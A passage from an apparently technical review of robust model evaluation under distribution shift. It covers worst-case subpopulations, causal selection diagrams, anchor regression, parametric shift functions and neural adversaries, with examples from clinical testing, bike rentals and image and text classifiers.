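| Prediction for X = 1 | 3.33 | 0 | 1.00 |

If positive outcomes are over-represented in the sample, both predictions are too high. At Γ = 1.5, the negative outcome could have a probability of 1/2 in either group, so the safest prediction for both is 0, which is what the conditional method gives. The joint adversary puts its extra weight on X = 1, where errors are larger, but extra weight on one group does not help a model that can already predict each group separately. The prediction for X = 0 stays the same, and the order of the two predictions reverses.

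The joint set also needs a larger Γ to cover the same bias, because its limit must also include differences in the measured inputs. The paper tested both approaches on two problems. One was predicting how long patients stay in intensive care, with artificial shifts. The other was training on an online mental health survey and testing on a telephone survey with a higher response rate. In both, the conditional method gave a better trade-off between accuracy on the original data and on the target.

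### When the worst subpopulation is implausible

In the testing simulation described earlier, the worst case was absurd even though the disease rate was fixed. Thams and colleagues worked out exactly which testing rates such a set allows. If clinicians test a share p of a group, the new rate can be anything from

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{p-(1-\beta)}{\beta}\right)\quad\text{to}\quad\min\left(1,\ \frac{p}{\beta}\right)$$

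The testing rates for sick and healthy patients move independently. The model in the simulation relies on sick patients being tested more often, so at every β the worst case has the lowest allowed rate for the sick and the highest for the healthy. For any β below 0.27, these rates are 0% and 100%.

A user can reply by choosing a larger β. At 0.75, the worst-case hospital tests 64% of sick patients and 36% of healthy ones, which might describe a hospital with a careless testing policy. But a large β may exclude changes that happen in practice. Suppose a hospital with a tight budget halves its testing of everyone, to 36.5% of sick patients and 13.5% of healthy ones. The diagnostic model's loss there is 0.424. The share of sick patients without a test rises from 27% to 63.5%, so β has to be about 0.425 for the set to include this hospital. At that β, the set also includes a hospital that tests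 63.5% of healthy patients and 36.5% of sick ones, and the bound on the loss is 0.549.

Converting β into an overall ordering rate doesn't solve this problem. In the sepsis study, the experts' limit of 50% applied to all patients together. Only about one in fifty had sepsis, so the limit barely constrains how often clinicians might test patients with sepsis.

β can differ across values of Z. Someone who expects only sick patients to lose access to tests could set β to 0.54 for the sick and 1 for the healthy. The worst case is then the hospital that tests half of its sick patients, and the bound is that hospital's actual loss of 0.4175. This requires an opinion about each group, which is hard to form when Z contains age and medical history.

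To avoid choosing β in advance, Li, Namkoong and Xia suggest fixing the highest acceptable loss and then finding the smallest subpopulation share at which the model still meets it. They propose this for marginal shifts, but it also works here. If a loss of 0.5 is acceptable for the diagnostic model, the conditional worst case meets it for every β down to 0.495. The loss can exceed 0.5 only at a hospital that leaves more than 55% of sick patients untested or tests more than 55% of healthy ones. Clinicians can judge whether such a hospital exists much more easily than they can judge a value of β. For real data, the answer becomes less precise as the share approaches zero, because the error bound grows.

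In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) choose the subpopulation size in a similar way. They evaluated a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, using 60,998 hospital stays and 91 patient and hospital characteristics, with no immutable variables. The model's AUROC was 0.986 overall and 0.919 on the worst 5%. They used a baseline model's AUROC of 0.944 as the minimum and found that performance on the worst 10% fell below it.

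A second algorithm then described that worst tenth in simple rules and found 13 groups on which the model did badly. The worst result was an AUROC of 0.81 for the 562 patients with both anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease. A hospital can look up how many such patients it has, so it doesn't need to judge whether the worst-case population as a whole is realistic. But the list can't include groups that are absent from the evaluation data, and the results for very rare groups are too noisy to trust.

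An implausible worst case is also harmless if the model passes anyway. The classical sepsis model beat qSOFA even on the subpopulations chosen to make it fail, so a reviewer who only wants to know whether it improves on qSOFA needn't decide which of those subpopulations could exist. Implausibility matters when the model fails, because the failure might come entirely from implausible hospitals. Thams and colleagues address this by describing the change with a formula that has a few adjustable parameters, which can keep the testing rates of sick and healthy patients moving together. They regard this approach as complementary to searching for worst-case subpopulations.

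## How does a causal graph say which parts may change?

A conditional set leaves the user to decide which variables are mutable and what to hold fixed. A causal graph gives a basis for that choice. It has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects. In the patient example, an arrow runs from disease status Y to the test order O, because clinicians order tests for people who look ill. Arrows also run from both of these to the test result R. The variables with arrows into V are its parents, written pa(V), and if the graph includes every common cause, the joint distribution is

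$$P(V_1,\dots,V_n)=\prod_i P(V_i\mid \mathrm{pa}(V_i))$$

For the patients, this gives P(Y) P(O | Y) P(R | Y, O). Each factor describes a mechanism, a separate process in the world. Cutting the testing budget changes P(O | Y), but it doesn't make anyone ill or alter the chemistry of the test. This independence of mechanisms is an assumption.

Other factorisations are equally valid mathematically, but their factors don't change separately. For example, if a hospital decides to test only half of its sick patients, both factors of P(O) P(Y | O) change. A set that allows only covariate shift in the test order holds P(Y | O) fixed, so it excludes this hospital however large the radius.

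A selection diagram, which Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim introduced, adds square nodes to the graph. An arrow from a square node to a variable means that the variable's mechanism may differ between settings, and all unmarked mechanisms stay the same. Someone who thinks only testing policies differ would draw one square node pointing at O. The resulting uncertainty set has no radius and contains every distribution of the form P(Y) ν(O | Y) P(R | Y, O), where ν can be any testing policy.

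Moving from P to one of these distributions is a soft intervention, which replaces one mechanism with another. The better-known intervention, do(O = o), sets O to the fixed value o regardless of its causes. It deletes the factor P(O | Y) from the formula and the arrows into O from the graph.

The same change in the data can have different causes. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. The inputs have a different distribution there, so investigators reweight the data as they would for covariate shift, with little benefit. The inputs differ because the hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which gives different readings for the same patient, so the right remedy is to recalibrate. On a selection diagram, the square node would point at the recorded vital signs,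 not at the patients' characteristics.

### Predictors that withstand any change

A predictor is stable if the relationship it uses is the same in every setting that the diagram allows. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, discuss a well-known failure in which a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die, because the hospital usually sent them straight to intensive care. The developers wanted to use the model to decide whom to admit, before any patient had received that care. If the data had recorded admission to intensive care, a model that included it would have been stable under changes in admission policy.

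The simplest stable predictor uses only the label's causal parents. Suppose there are no hidden common causes and the adversary may change every mechanism except the label's, without limit. For any distribution of the parents, the adversary can turn all the other variables into pure noise. With squared error, the best predictor is then E[Y | pa(Y)]. Its loss stays the same however the other variables change, so no predictor has a lower worst-case loss.

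This can discard a lot of information. The disease has no parents in the patient graph, so the predictor ignores even the test result and gives everyone a 50% risk.

The surgery estimator keeps more information. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria explain it in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (2018) with a model that diagnoses lung cancer (T) from chest pain (C) and aspirin use (A). Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which the data don't record, raises the risk of cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin. Prescribing policies differ between hospitals, so the graph has a square node pointing at A.

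An ordinary model of P(T | A, C) is unstable because aspirin use is a clue to smoking, and how good a clue depends on the hospital's policy. Dropping aspirin doesn't help, since chest pain depends on aspirin too. The only stable choice of inputs is none at all. The surgery estimator instead predicts as if someone had set each patient's aspirin use by hand to its actual value:

$$P(T\mid C, do(A)) \propto P(T)\,P(C\mid T,A)$$

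The policy no longer appears in the formula, but the model still uses chest pain and accounts for aspirin's effect on it. For the patient example, the same approach gives P(Y) P(R | Y, O), which uses the test result but not the fact that someone ordered a test.

Hidden variables sometimes make such a formula impossible to calculate from the data. The algorithm therefore tries every set of unmarked inputs, keeps the formulas it can calculate, and picks the one that predicts best on held-out training data. If it finds none, no stable surgery estimator exists. The algorithm can also handle a change in the label's own mechanism, in which case no choice of inputs gives a stable P(T | inputs).

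### The price of unlimited protection

Stable predictors protect against changes of any size, including ones that will never happen. Suppose the test order is the only input. An ordinary model predicts a 73% risk for tested patients and 27% for untested ones, while a stable model predicts 50% for everyone. At the home hospital, the ordinary model's average squared error is 0.197 and the stable model's is 0.25. The ordinary model's error rises if clinicians test fewer sick patients, and it equals the stable model's when they test half of them. The stable model is better only below that rate, or if clinicians also test more healthy patients. At an unrealistic hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones, the ordinary model's error is 0.533.

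Subbaswamy and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation of the aspirin example. The surgery estimator's error stayed nearly constant as the prescribing policy changed, while ordinary regression's error grew quickly. But ordinary regression was more accurate for policies close to those in the training data. Butler and colleagues note that unstable relationships may still be useful, and that many strategies may work if a shift is weak. They suggest using the stable relationships as a baseline for what to expect after deployment.

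### Adding a radius to the graph

Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts*, limit the size of the change as well as its location. Their set, called RISe (Robustness with Intersection Sets), contains the distributions that an intervention on the marked variables Z can produce, provided that the new distribution of Z is close to the old one:

$$\mathcal{U}=\left\{Q:\ Q=P(V\mid do(Z\sim\nu)),\quad D(\nu\,\|\,P(Z))\le\delta\right\}$$

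Here V is the set of all variables, ν is the new distribution of Z, and D is a divergence. The setup assumes that there are no unmeasured common causes and that the marked variables have no parents other than the square node.

Under these assumptions, the set is a bounded marginal shift. The proof is short:

1. Because Z has no parents and nothing is hidden, the joint distribution is P(Z) times the mechanisms of the other variables. The product of those mechanisms is P(rest | Z).
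2. The intervention replaces P(Z) with ν(Z) and leaves the other mechanisms alone, so Q = ν(Z) P(rest | Z).
3. The density ratio Q/P is therefore ν(Z)/P(Z). An f-divergence depends only on this ratio, so the divergence between the joint distributions equals the divergence between the distributions of Z.

The uncertainty set is exactly the overlap between a divergence ball around the joint distribution and the unlimited set from the selection diagram.

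If the divergence is a cap on the density ratio, this is marginal DRO with Z as the shifting attributes, and Singh and colleagues use the existing marginal DRO solver. So for prediction, the graph adds no new mathematics, but it gives a reason to choose Z and to believe that everything else stays fixed given Z. In particular, it shows which inputs cause the label and which the label causes, which a list of dataset columns can't do.

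The assumption about parents is restrictive. It rules out a new testing policy, because disease status is a parent of the test order. The definition extends to such changes, but the researchers left solving the extended problem to future work.

### Does the intersection help?

Singh and colleagues tested RISe on simulated data in which the label, Y, has one cause, X_c, and one effect, X_e. X_c is centred on −4 in a minority group and on 4 in the majority. Y is X_c²/8 plus noise, and X_e is Y²/8 plus noise. They trained on 2,000 records and tested on 2,000 more, with the minority's share rising from 20% to 90%. All the models were linear with no intercept, so none could fit the curve.

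Ordinary training did best when the test data resembled the training data, but its error rose as the shift grew. Among the DRO methods, joint DRO had the highest error, followed by RISe with both inputs marked. RISe with only X_c marked had the lowest error, which stayed low for both small and large shifts. Each step from joint DRO to RISe with only X_c marked removes from the uncertainty set changes that didn't occur in the test data.

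The predictor that used only the causal parent did badly, although X_c was the only variable whose mechanism changed. A straight line through the origin needs a positive slope to fit the majority and a negative one to fit the minority, so no single line fits both. If the minority is 20% of the training data and the noise terms in the published equations are variances, those equations give a best slope of about 0.37. The squared error of that line is about 18 for the minority and 3.5 for the majority, so its average error rises from about 6 to about 16 over the range of shifts tested. The guarantee for causal parents doesn't apply here because it requires a model that can represent the true relationship.

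This experiment favours RISe because it deliberately uses a model that cannot fit the true relationship. If the model could fit it and none of the inputs were an effect of the label, ordinary training, RISe and the causal predictor would all give the same answer under squared error. The researchers also tuned every method separately for each test set, which nobody could do before deployment.

### Anchor regression

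Anchor regression, which Dominik Rothenhäusler and colleagues developed, is the linear case with bounded shifts in the mean. It needs an anchor A, a recorded variable that none of the others affects, such as the season. The anchor may influence the inputs, the label and hidden variables. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, give its objective as

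$$\min_\beta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\big((I-\Pi_A)(Y-X^\top\beta)\big)^2\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\big(\Pi_A(Y-X^\top\beta)\big)^2\right]$$

where Π_A picks out the part of the prediction error that a linear function of the anchor can predict, and I leaves the error unchanged. With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ puts a higher penalty on errors that vary with the season.

The solution also minimises the worst-case squared error over a set of shifts. These shifts act in the same directions as the anchor, and their mean square is at most γ times what the anchor produced in the training data. For example, if the seasons typically move the temperature 5 degrees from its average, γ = 4 covers shifts of 10 degrees. As γ goes to infinity, the predictor becomes invariant to the anchor, if an invariant predictor exists. The set excludes any direction in which the anchor didn't move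 the training data, so past variation determines its shape and the user chooses only its size.

Subbaswamy and colleagues compared how well anchor regression and the surgery estimator predict bike rentals from the weather, using 17,379 hours of data from two years. To test the models on each season, they trained them on the other three seasons of the same year. They had to guess the graph. They assumed that unrecorded factors linked to time affect both weather and rentals, and that the mechanisms for temperature, humidity and wind speed change with the season. The table summarises their eight results, as squared errors in the square root of hourly rentals.

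| Method | Average over eight seasons | Worst season |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 33.9 | 47.7 |
| Anchor regression | 33.5 | 46.7 |
| Search for a stable subset of inputs | 38.3 | 48.2 |
| Surgery estimator | 34.7 | 54.8 |

The surgery estimator had the lowest error in three of the eight seasons, but also the highest single-season error of any method. Anchor regression matched or beat ordinary regression in every season, though never by more than one point. The researchers suggest that bounded shifts are a reasonable assumption for this problem. They still prefer stable methods for safety-critical uses, because anchor regression requires the user to choose γ without knowing how different the new setting will be.

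### Moving outcomes along the graph

An ordinary Wasserstein ball ignores causal relations, so the adversary can make a population older without changing anything that depends on age. *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) compares four kinds of transport. At a given radius, each set in the table contains the one below it.

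| Type of transport | What it must preserve |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing |
| Adapted | The order in which variables arise |
| Graph-causal | The graph, so each variable depends only on its parents |
| Structural | The graph and the equations |

In a two-variable example, education equals α times age plus noise. Structural transport converts each person's data into the underlying noise terms, moves each noise term separately, and converts the result back through the equations. If α = 0.5, making everyone one unit older also adds half a unit of education. The adversary can also shift or spread out the noise in education, but it can't change α. This suits a user who expects populations to differ but their causal relations to stay the same.

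The researchers estimated how much lower the worst-case loss becomes when transport must preserve the equations as well as the graph. With a radius of 0.4, the graph-causal worst case was 29.6% higher than the structural one when the loss was the squared difference between age and education, but only 1.9% higher when it was their squared sum. With a radius of 0.1, the gaps were 5.5% and 1.1%. These figures are rough. No method computes the graph-causal worst case directly, so the researchers searched 10,000 random distributions for each set.

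Structural sets also need less data when they are meant to cover sampling error. The radius of an ordinary Wasserstein ball shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d) for N records and d variables, so with ten variables, halving the radius takes 1,024 times as much data. If the equations are known and each noise term is a single number, the W₁ radius shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/2), and halving it takes four times as much data.

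The method assumes additive noise and no hidden common causes. It also lacks a dual that would make training practical, and Ehyaei and colleagues leave real applications to later work. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, also place a Wasserstein ball around the noise distribution and keep the equations fixed. They do this to learn maps between detailed and simplified causal models.

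### Causal robustness without a graph

Yang and colleagues propose a method that needs only one dataset and no graph or anchor. Suppose the label is g₀(X) plus noise, where g₀ is the causal predictor and the noise is independent of g₀(X). The average squared error of g₀ is then the same for people with low predictions as for people with high ones. Predictors that rely on effects of the label often lack this property.

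To check a predictor g, the method selects everyone whose prediction is at most s and compares their average error with the overall average. Each such selection is a synthetic environment. With R for the squared error, the penalty combines the differences over all thresholds s:

$$T(g)=\int\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\mathbf{1}\{g(X)\le s\}\big]-\mathbb{E}[R]\,P(g(X)\le s)\Big)^2\,dP_g(s)$$

where P_g is the distribution of the predictions. Training minimises E[R] + λT(g). This equals a worst-case loss over reweightings of people by their predicted value, with a charge for large reweightings (some of which may use negative weights). These are all covariate shifts, so the guarantee doesn't extend to a change in how the label produces its effects.

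Protection against that kind of change depends on whether a large λ leads to g₀. This happens only if no predictor with constant error is correlated with the noise, a condition that a single dataset can't verify. The condition fails, for example, when all the variables are jointly normal and ordinary least squares differs from g₀. Least squares then also has constant error, and the method returns it instead of g₀.

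In a simulation with deliberately non-normal noise, one input caused the label, and the label caused the other input. The researchers then changed how the label affected that input.

| Method | No change | Effect reversed | Effect doubled, with triple the noise | Effect reversed and doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 2.86 | 9.17 | 8.93 | 13.86 |
| Synthetic environments, λ = 10⁶ | 4.01 | 4.03 | 4.02 | 4.01 |

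The method nearly recovered the causal predictor, but its error was 40% higher when nothing changed. In a second version with a weak anchor, its worst-case error was 4.22, compared with 6.56 for anchor regression.

They also tried it on gene expression in human cells, training only on untreated cells and testing on 50 groups of cells in which researchers had suppressed a gene. The highest error in any group was 0.741, compared with 1.113 for ordinary regression. But they picked λ by looking at the test results, and the best value was always the largest one they tried. In a nonlinear simulation, a λ of 10,000 gave a predictor further from g₀ than ordinary training did, while a λ of 100 gave a closer one. They don't yet have a rule for choosing λ from the data.

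### When the graph is wrong or disputed

Butler and colleagues warn that causal graphs of real systems are often misspecified or incomplete. A single omission can reverse a conclusion. If the expert in the lung cancer example leaves out smoking, the graph no longer links cancer to aspirin prescriptions. The ordinary model P(T | A, C) then appears stable, and the expert would deploy the model that the surgery estimator was meant to replace. Marking a mechanism as changeable when it never changes leaves the guarantee intact but wastes information.

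Data can settle some disputes about a graph. A user can test whether certain variables are independent given others, as the graph implies, and records from several hospitals can show that a supposedly fixed mechanism differs between them. But data on two variables alone can't show which way the arrow between them points. "Disease affects testing" and "testing affects disease" fit the same table of patients equally well, and a user can rule out the second only by knowing how hospitals work. Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest learning from data the whole class of graphs that fit equally well, and checking how much the solution varies across them.

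If experts still disagree, an evaluator can calculate the worst case under each graph and report the highest. If one expert thinks only testing rates vary and another thinks only the disease rate does, the evaluator would report the bound for testing rates, which is higher for the diagnostic model. That bound holds if either expert is right, and is still lower than the joint ball's bound because it doesn't cover hospitals where both rates differ.

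## How can experts limit the direction and size of a change?

A selection diagram marks which mechanisms may change, but experts often know more. They may think, for example, that hospitals differ in how much they test overall, but that every hospital tests sick patients more often than healthy ones. Thams and colleagues build such opinions into a shift function, a formula that describes the change. The function sets the direction of the change, and bounds on its parameters limit the size. They call the resulting uncertainty set a parametric robustness set.

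### Shifting the log-odds

The method applies to any mechanism P(W | Z) in the conditional exponential family, which means that it has the form

$$P(W\mid Z)=g(W)\,\exp\big(\eta(Z)^\top T(W)-h(\eta(Z))\big)$$

Here g gives each value of W a baseline weight, and T(W) is a numerical summary of that value. The natural parameter η(Z) determines how strongly the distribution of W favours high values of T(W) for people with a given Z, and h rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. For a yes-or-no variable with probability p, η is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Every distribution of a yes-or-no or categorical variable fits this form, however it depends on Z, and so do normal, Poisson and gamma distributions.

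The user adds a shift function s(Z; δ) to η(Z) and leaves the other mechanisms alone. When δ is 0, the shift function is 0 too. The density ratio is then

$$w_\delta=\exp\big(s(Z;\delta)^\top T(W)+h(\eta(Z))-h(\eta(Z)+s(Z;\delta))\big)$$

If several mechanisms shift, the ratio is the product of their separate ratios. It is never zero or infinite, so the shifted distribution has the same possible outcomes as P.

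In the patient example, W is the test order and Z is disease status. The testing rates are 27% for healthy patients and 73% for sick ones, which correspond to log-odds of about −1 and 1. A user who thinks the two rates could change independently gives each its own parameter, while one who expects only a general rise or fall in testing uses a single parameter for both. The table shows the worst case when neither log-odds can move by more than 1.

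| What may shift | Healthy patients tested | Sick patients tested | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27% | 73% | 0.349 |
| Both rates, by the same amount | 12% | 50% | 0.380 |
| Both rates, separately | 50% | 50% | 0.475 |

With separate shifts, the worst hospital orders tests without regard to disease, so a test order no longer helps predict disease. With a common shift, the worst hospital tests everyone less often but still tests sick patients much more often than healthy ones. The density ratios for this second hospital are 1.86 for sick untested patients, 0.68 for sick tested ones, 1.2 for healthy untested ones and 0.44 for healthy tested ones.

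DRO selects a different model depending on whether experts allow separate shifts or only a common one. The rival model has a loss of 0.4 everywhere, so DRO selects it under separate shifts. Under a common shift, DRO selects the original model, whose loss is at most 0.380. But allowing only a common shift excludes the hospital that tests half of its sick patients and the usual 27% of its healthy ones, where the original model's loss is 0.4175.

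### Choosing the limits with experts

Few clinicians think in log-odds, but a limit on that scale can suit both common and rare events. Adding ten percentage points to a rate of 60% may be plausible, but adding them to a rate of 0.01% makes the event a thousand times as common. A log-odds shift of 0.44 raises 60% to 70%, but raises 0.01% only to about 0.016%. For a normally distributed variable such as age, the user can measure the shift in standard deviations instead.

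Thams and colleagues also prove that each value of a common log-odds shift corresponds to exactly one overall rate, so an expert can state the limit as a rate. In the patient example, a shift of up to 1 in either direction means a hospital tests between 31% and 69% of all patients.

They suggest working out the limits in rounds. The evaluator finds the worst case, shows the experts the loss along with the testing rates that produce it, and tightens the set if the rates are unrealistic. They illustrate this with their simulated testing model, which is 75% accurate on the original distribution:

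1. With no limits, the worst case is the same absurd hospital that the subpopulation method found, with an accuracy of 16%.
2. They limit the difference between the shifts for sick and healthy patients to 1. The worst hospital now tests nobody, and accuracy is 50%.
3. They allow only a common shift, and let overall testing fall by at most 20 percentage points. Accuracy is 69%.

However, an evaluator who wants a good result could keep tightening the uncertainty set until they get one. The experts need to judge the testing rates on their own merits, ideally before they see the accuracy.

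Whether a shift changes testing by the same amount for everyone also depends on the scale. When the hospital halves its testing of everyone, to 36.5% of sick patients and 13.5% of healthy ones, the log-odds fall by 1.55 for the sick and 0.86 for the healthy, so this isn't a common shift. A common shift, which lowers both log-odds equally, leaves 41% of sick patients and 9% of healthy ones tested if it halves overall testing, and the loss is 0.398 instead of 0.424. The method lets users choose the shift function, so a user who expects proportional cuts should write one that produces them.

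The shift function can also depend on variables that the mechanism ignored before. For example, clinicians might start to take age into account when they order tests. The only condition is that the arrows this adds to the causal graph don't create a loop.

The calculation works even for a factor that isn't a mechanism, but the answer may then describe an impossible change. Suppose age affects both disease and testing, but the user shifts P(O | Y) without conditioning on age. The shifted population then has a different age distribution, which no testing policy could cause.

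### Approximating the loss

Once the user has chosen a value of δ, reweighting the data by w_δ gives the expected loss. Thams and colleagues also derive an approximation that needs no density ratios. For a single parameter added directly to η, the derivation has three steps:

1. The derivative of log w_δ with respect to δ is T(W) minus its average given Z under the shifted distribution.
2. The derivative of the expected loss is therefore the average of ℓ times this deviation. At δ = 0, that is the average covariance between the loss and T(W) among people with the same Z.
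3. Differentiating again gives the covariance between the loss and the squared deviation ε², where ε = T(W) − E[T(W) | Z].

Together these give a second-order Taylor approximation:

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell]\approx\mathbb{E}[\ell]+\delta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{cov}(\ell,T(W)\mid Z)\big]+\tfrac12\delta^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{cov}(\ell,\varepsilon^2\mid Z)\big]$$

For the diagnostic model, a test lowers the average loss of sick patients by 0.6 and raises that of healthy ones by 0.5. The variance of the test order is 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.197 in both groups, so its covariance with the loss is −0.118 for sick patients and 0.099 for healthy ones, with an average of −0.0099. The average covariance of the loss with ε² is 0.0499. For a common shift of −1, the approximation gives 0.3485 + 0.0099 + 0.0249, or about 0.383, close to the exact 0.380.

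The approximation gets worse as the shift grows. At a shift of −2 it gives a loss of 0.468, when the exact loss is 0.432. At −4 it gives 0.787, although a hospital that tested nobody would have a loss of only 0.5. The approximation is a parabola, so it keeps rising even though testing rates can't go below zero.

With real data, the evaluator fits one model that predicts the loss from Z and another that predicts T(W) from Z, then estimates the covariances by averaging the products of the two models' errors. The evaluator needs only the recorded losses, not access to the diagnostic model.

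Thams and colleagues show that the approximation's error is at most δ²/2 times the largest change in the covariance with ε² along the path from the original distribution to the shifted one. The approximation is exact in the linear setting of anchor regression.

### Finding the worst shift

With one or two parameters, an evaluator can try a grid of values. With dozens, a grid is impossible, and the reweighted loss can have many separate peaks, so a search may stop at the wrong one. The approximation turns this into a standard problem. Write g for the vector of first derivatives and H for the matrix of second derivatives:

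$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\lambda}\ g^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta$$

This is the trust-region problem. It can have several peaks too, but its dual has the same value because there is only one quadratic constraint. When the limit binds, the solution satisfies (μI − H)δ = g for some number μ at least as large as every eigenvalue of H. The search over all the parameters then becomes a search over μ, which is fast.

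For example, suppose the shifts for healthy and sick patients may differ, but their squares must sum to at most 1. The solution raises the log-odds by 0.62 for healthy patients and lowers them by 0.79 for sick patients. The approximate loss is 0.438, and the exact loss at that shift is 0.436.

The user can let some parameters move further than others by replacing the sphere with an ellipsoid. Separate limits on each parameter, as in the 0.475 case, form a box, which the guarantee of a fast solution doesn't cover.

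The approximation also reduces the noise from large density ratios. In a simple case, the mean of a normal variable moves by δ standard deviations and the loss is the variable itself. Formulas from Thams and colleagues imply that the reweighting (importance sampling) estimate has 1.3 times the variance of the approximation at δ = 1, about 11 times at δ = 2 and more than 800 times at δ = 3. Reweighting works much better for yes-or-no variables, because the weights are bounded. In Thams and colleagues' simulations of test ordering, the reweighting estimate stayed close to the true loss after the approximation had drifted from it.

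### A test on artificial faces

Thams and colleagues tested the search on a classifier that predicts gender from photographs of faces. They used artificial faces from an image generator trained on CelebA so that they would know the true effect of every shift. A causal graph set the frequency of eight attributes besides gender, such as baldness, glasses and lipstick. Each attribute had a separate parameter for every combination of its parents' values, for 31 in total. They limited the length of δ to at most 2.

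They repeated the search on 100 simulated datasets of 1,000 images each. The classifier was 91.2% accurate before any shift. The shifts found using the approximation lowered its accuracy by 3.8 percentage points on average, compared with 2.2 for those found using reweighting. The approximation found the more harmful shift in 96 of the 100 datasets, and took 0.01 seconds on average, compared with 2.14 for reweighting.

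One typical shift raised the share of older women who are bald from 4.7% to 10.9% and lowered the share of young women wearing lipstick from 92.4% to 86.8%. This suggests that the classifier relies on baldness and lipstick. None of 400 random shifts of the same size reduced the classifier's performance as much.

The researchers then allowed larger shifts:

| | Limit of 2 | Limit of 6 | Limit of 10 |
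|---|---|---|---|
| **Shift found by the approximation** | | | |
| True accuracy | 87.4% | 73.6% | 64.8% |
| Accuracy predicted by the approximation | 86.3% | 71.1% | 46.6% |
| Accuracy predicted by reweighting | 86.3% | 71.5% | 62.5% |
| **Shift found by reweighting** | | | |
| True accuracy | 88.9% | 74.6% | 59.6% |
| Accuracy predicted by reweighting | 82.1% | 46.3% | 13.0% |

The reweighting search goes wrong because it selects low estimates, some of which are low only by chance. The most reliable approach was to find the shift with the approximation and then estimate its effect by reweighting. At a limit of 10, however, some shifts were more harmful than the one found with the approximation. The true worst-case loss can therefore be higher than the reported estimate.

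Nobody with knowledge of faces chose these limits, and a single cap on the length of δ treats all 31 parameters alike. The experiment is good evidence that the search works, but it doesn't show that experts can specify realistic sets.

The method also needs data on every variable whose mechanism shifts and on that mechanism's inputs. It can represent glasses becoming more common, but not a new camera that changes how every face looks. It only evaluates a finished model. Training against these sets would mean repeating the search as the model changes, and Thams and colleagues leave open whether that is practical.

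### Choosing decisions with bounded equations

Avery, Pendse and Jensen (2025), in *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms*, use a similar set to choose treatments. In their example, a hospital wants a rule for prescribing cholesterol medication but isn't sure how strongly cholesterol affects heart disease. Each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. The user sets a lower and an upper limit for every uncertain weight, intercept and noise level. The limits can come from published studies, or from fitting the equations separately to data from different cities and taking the smallest and largest values.

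An optimiser finds the worst values within the limits, and the method then picks the best treatment rule for those values. As with the separate shifts in the patient example, the method assumes that every variable's worst mechanism can occur at once, and it can be just as pessimistic.

The researchers compared their method with KL balls on simulated data and on data from a Michigan experiment that tested several ways of encouraging people to vote. For the voting data, they used full records from five cities and only the information about voters from five others. Their estimates of the worst-case outcome were closer to the truth than those from KL balls on both datasets. On the voting data, however, their treatment rules did no better than those from KL balls, and slightly worse at some sample sizes. On the simulated data, their rules were more consistent, and one of the two KL methods did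 not converge.

### Letting a neural network choose the shift

Shift functions suit tables of patient data better than text, because the ways sentences may change are hard to list. *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2021) proposes using a neural network as the adversary instead. The uncertainty set contains the distributions that a chosen type of generative model can represent within a KL limit. For text, this is a language model that assigns a probability to each pair of sentence and label.

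Training starts with a language model fitted to the original data. The classifier and the adversary then learn together:

1. The classifier trains on real examples. Each one's weight is its probability under the adversary divided by its probability under the original language model.
2. The adversary trains to imitate the real data with weights proportional to e^(ℓ/τ), where τ is a constant that the user chooses.

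These exponential weights are the worst case for a KL ball, but here the adversary has to reproduce them with a language model. It can easily make a certain kind of sentence more common, but singling out scattered mistakes should be harder.

In one small test, the adversary had only two parameters, much like a shift function. It could move the centre of a normal distribution over two inputs, while the label's relation to the inputs stayed fixed. The data came from two groups, one 50 times as large as the other. Compared with ordinary training, training against this adversary raised accuracy in the worse group from 50% to 64% but lowered average accuracy from 85% to 77%. When the adversary maximised the classifier's loss with no KL limit, training failed every time.

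A language model is slow to run, and many kinds of data lack a generative model that can calculate exact probabilities. A follow-up paper, *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios* (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2022), instead uses an ordinary classifier-style network to compute the density ratio directly. Each example's weight is proportional to e^f, where f is the network's output, and the weights add up to 1 within each training batch. A penalty on the KL divergence keeps the weights from becoming too uneven. The density ratio of Thams and colleagues is also exponential, but its exponent is a formula that an expert can read.

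The table gives accuracy in the worst-off group. BiasedSST contains film reviews, with "so" added by the researchers to the start of 95% of the negative ones and 5% of the positive ones. FDCL18 contains about 100,000 tweets, which the model classifies as hateful, abusive, spam or normal. Its groups are based on label and dialect. In CelebA, the model predicts hair colour.

| Method | BiasedSST | FDCL18 | CelebA |
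|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.2% | 19.6% | 40.3% |
| KL ball | 28.1% | 17.5% | 43.3% |
| Generative adversary | 35.0% | 30.3% | – |
| Density ratio network | 50.7% | 53.5% | 55.8% |
| Training with known groups | 67.7% | 55.2% | 89.2% |

The density ratio network did best among the methods that don't use group labels in training. On FDCL18 it nearly matched training with group labels, but its average accuracy was 76.6%, compared with 81.6% for ordinary training. On CelebA it was 33 points behind the method trained with group labels.

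These methods use domain knowledge only in the choice of network. A clinician can say whether a hospital would test 12% of its healthy patients, but can't tell from a network's weights whether the shift they represent could happen.

### Adversaries that create new cases

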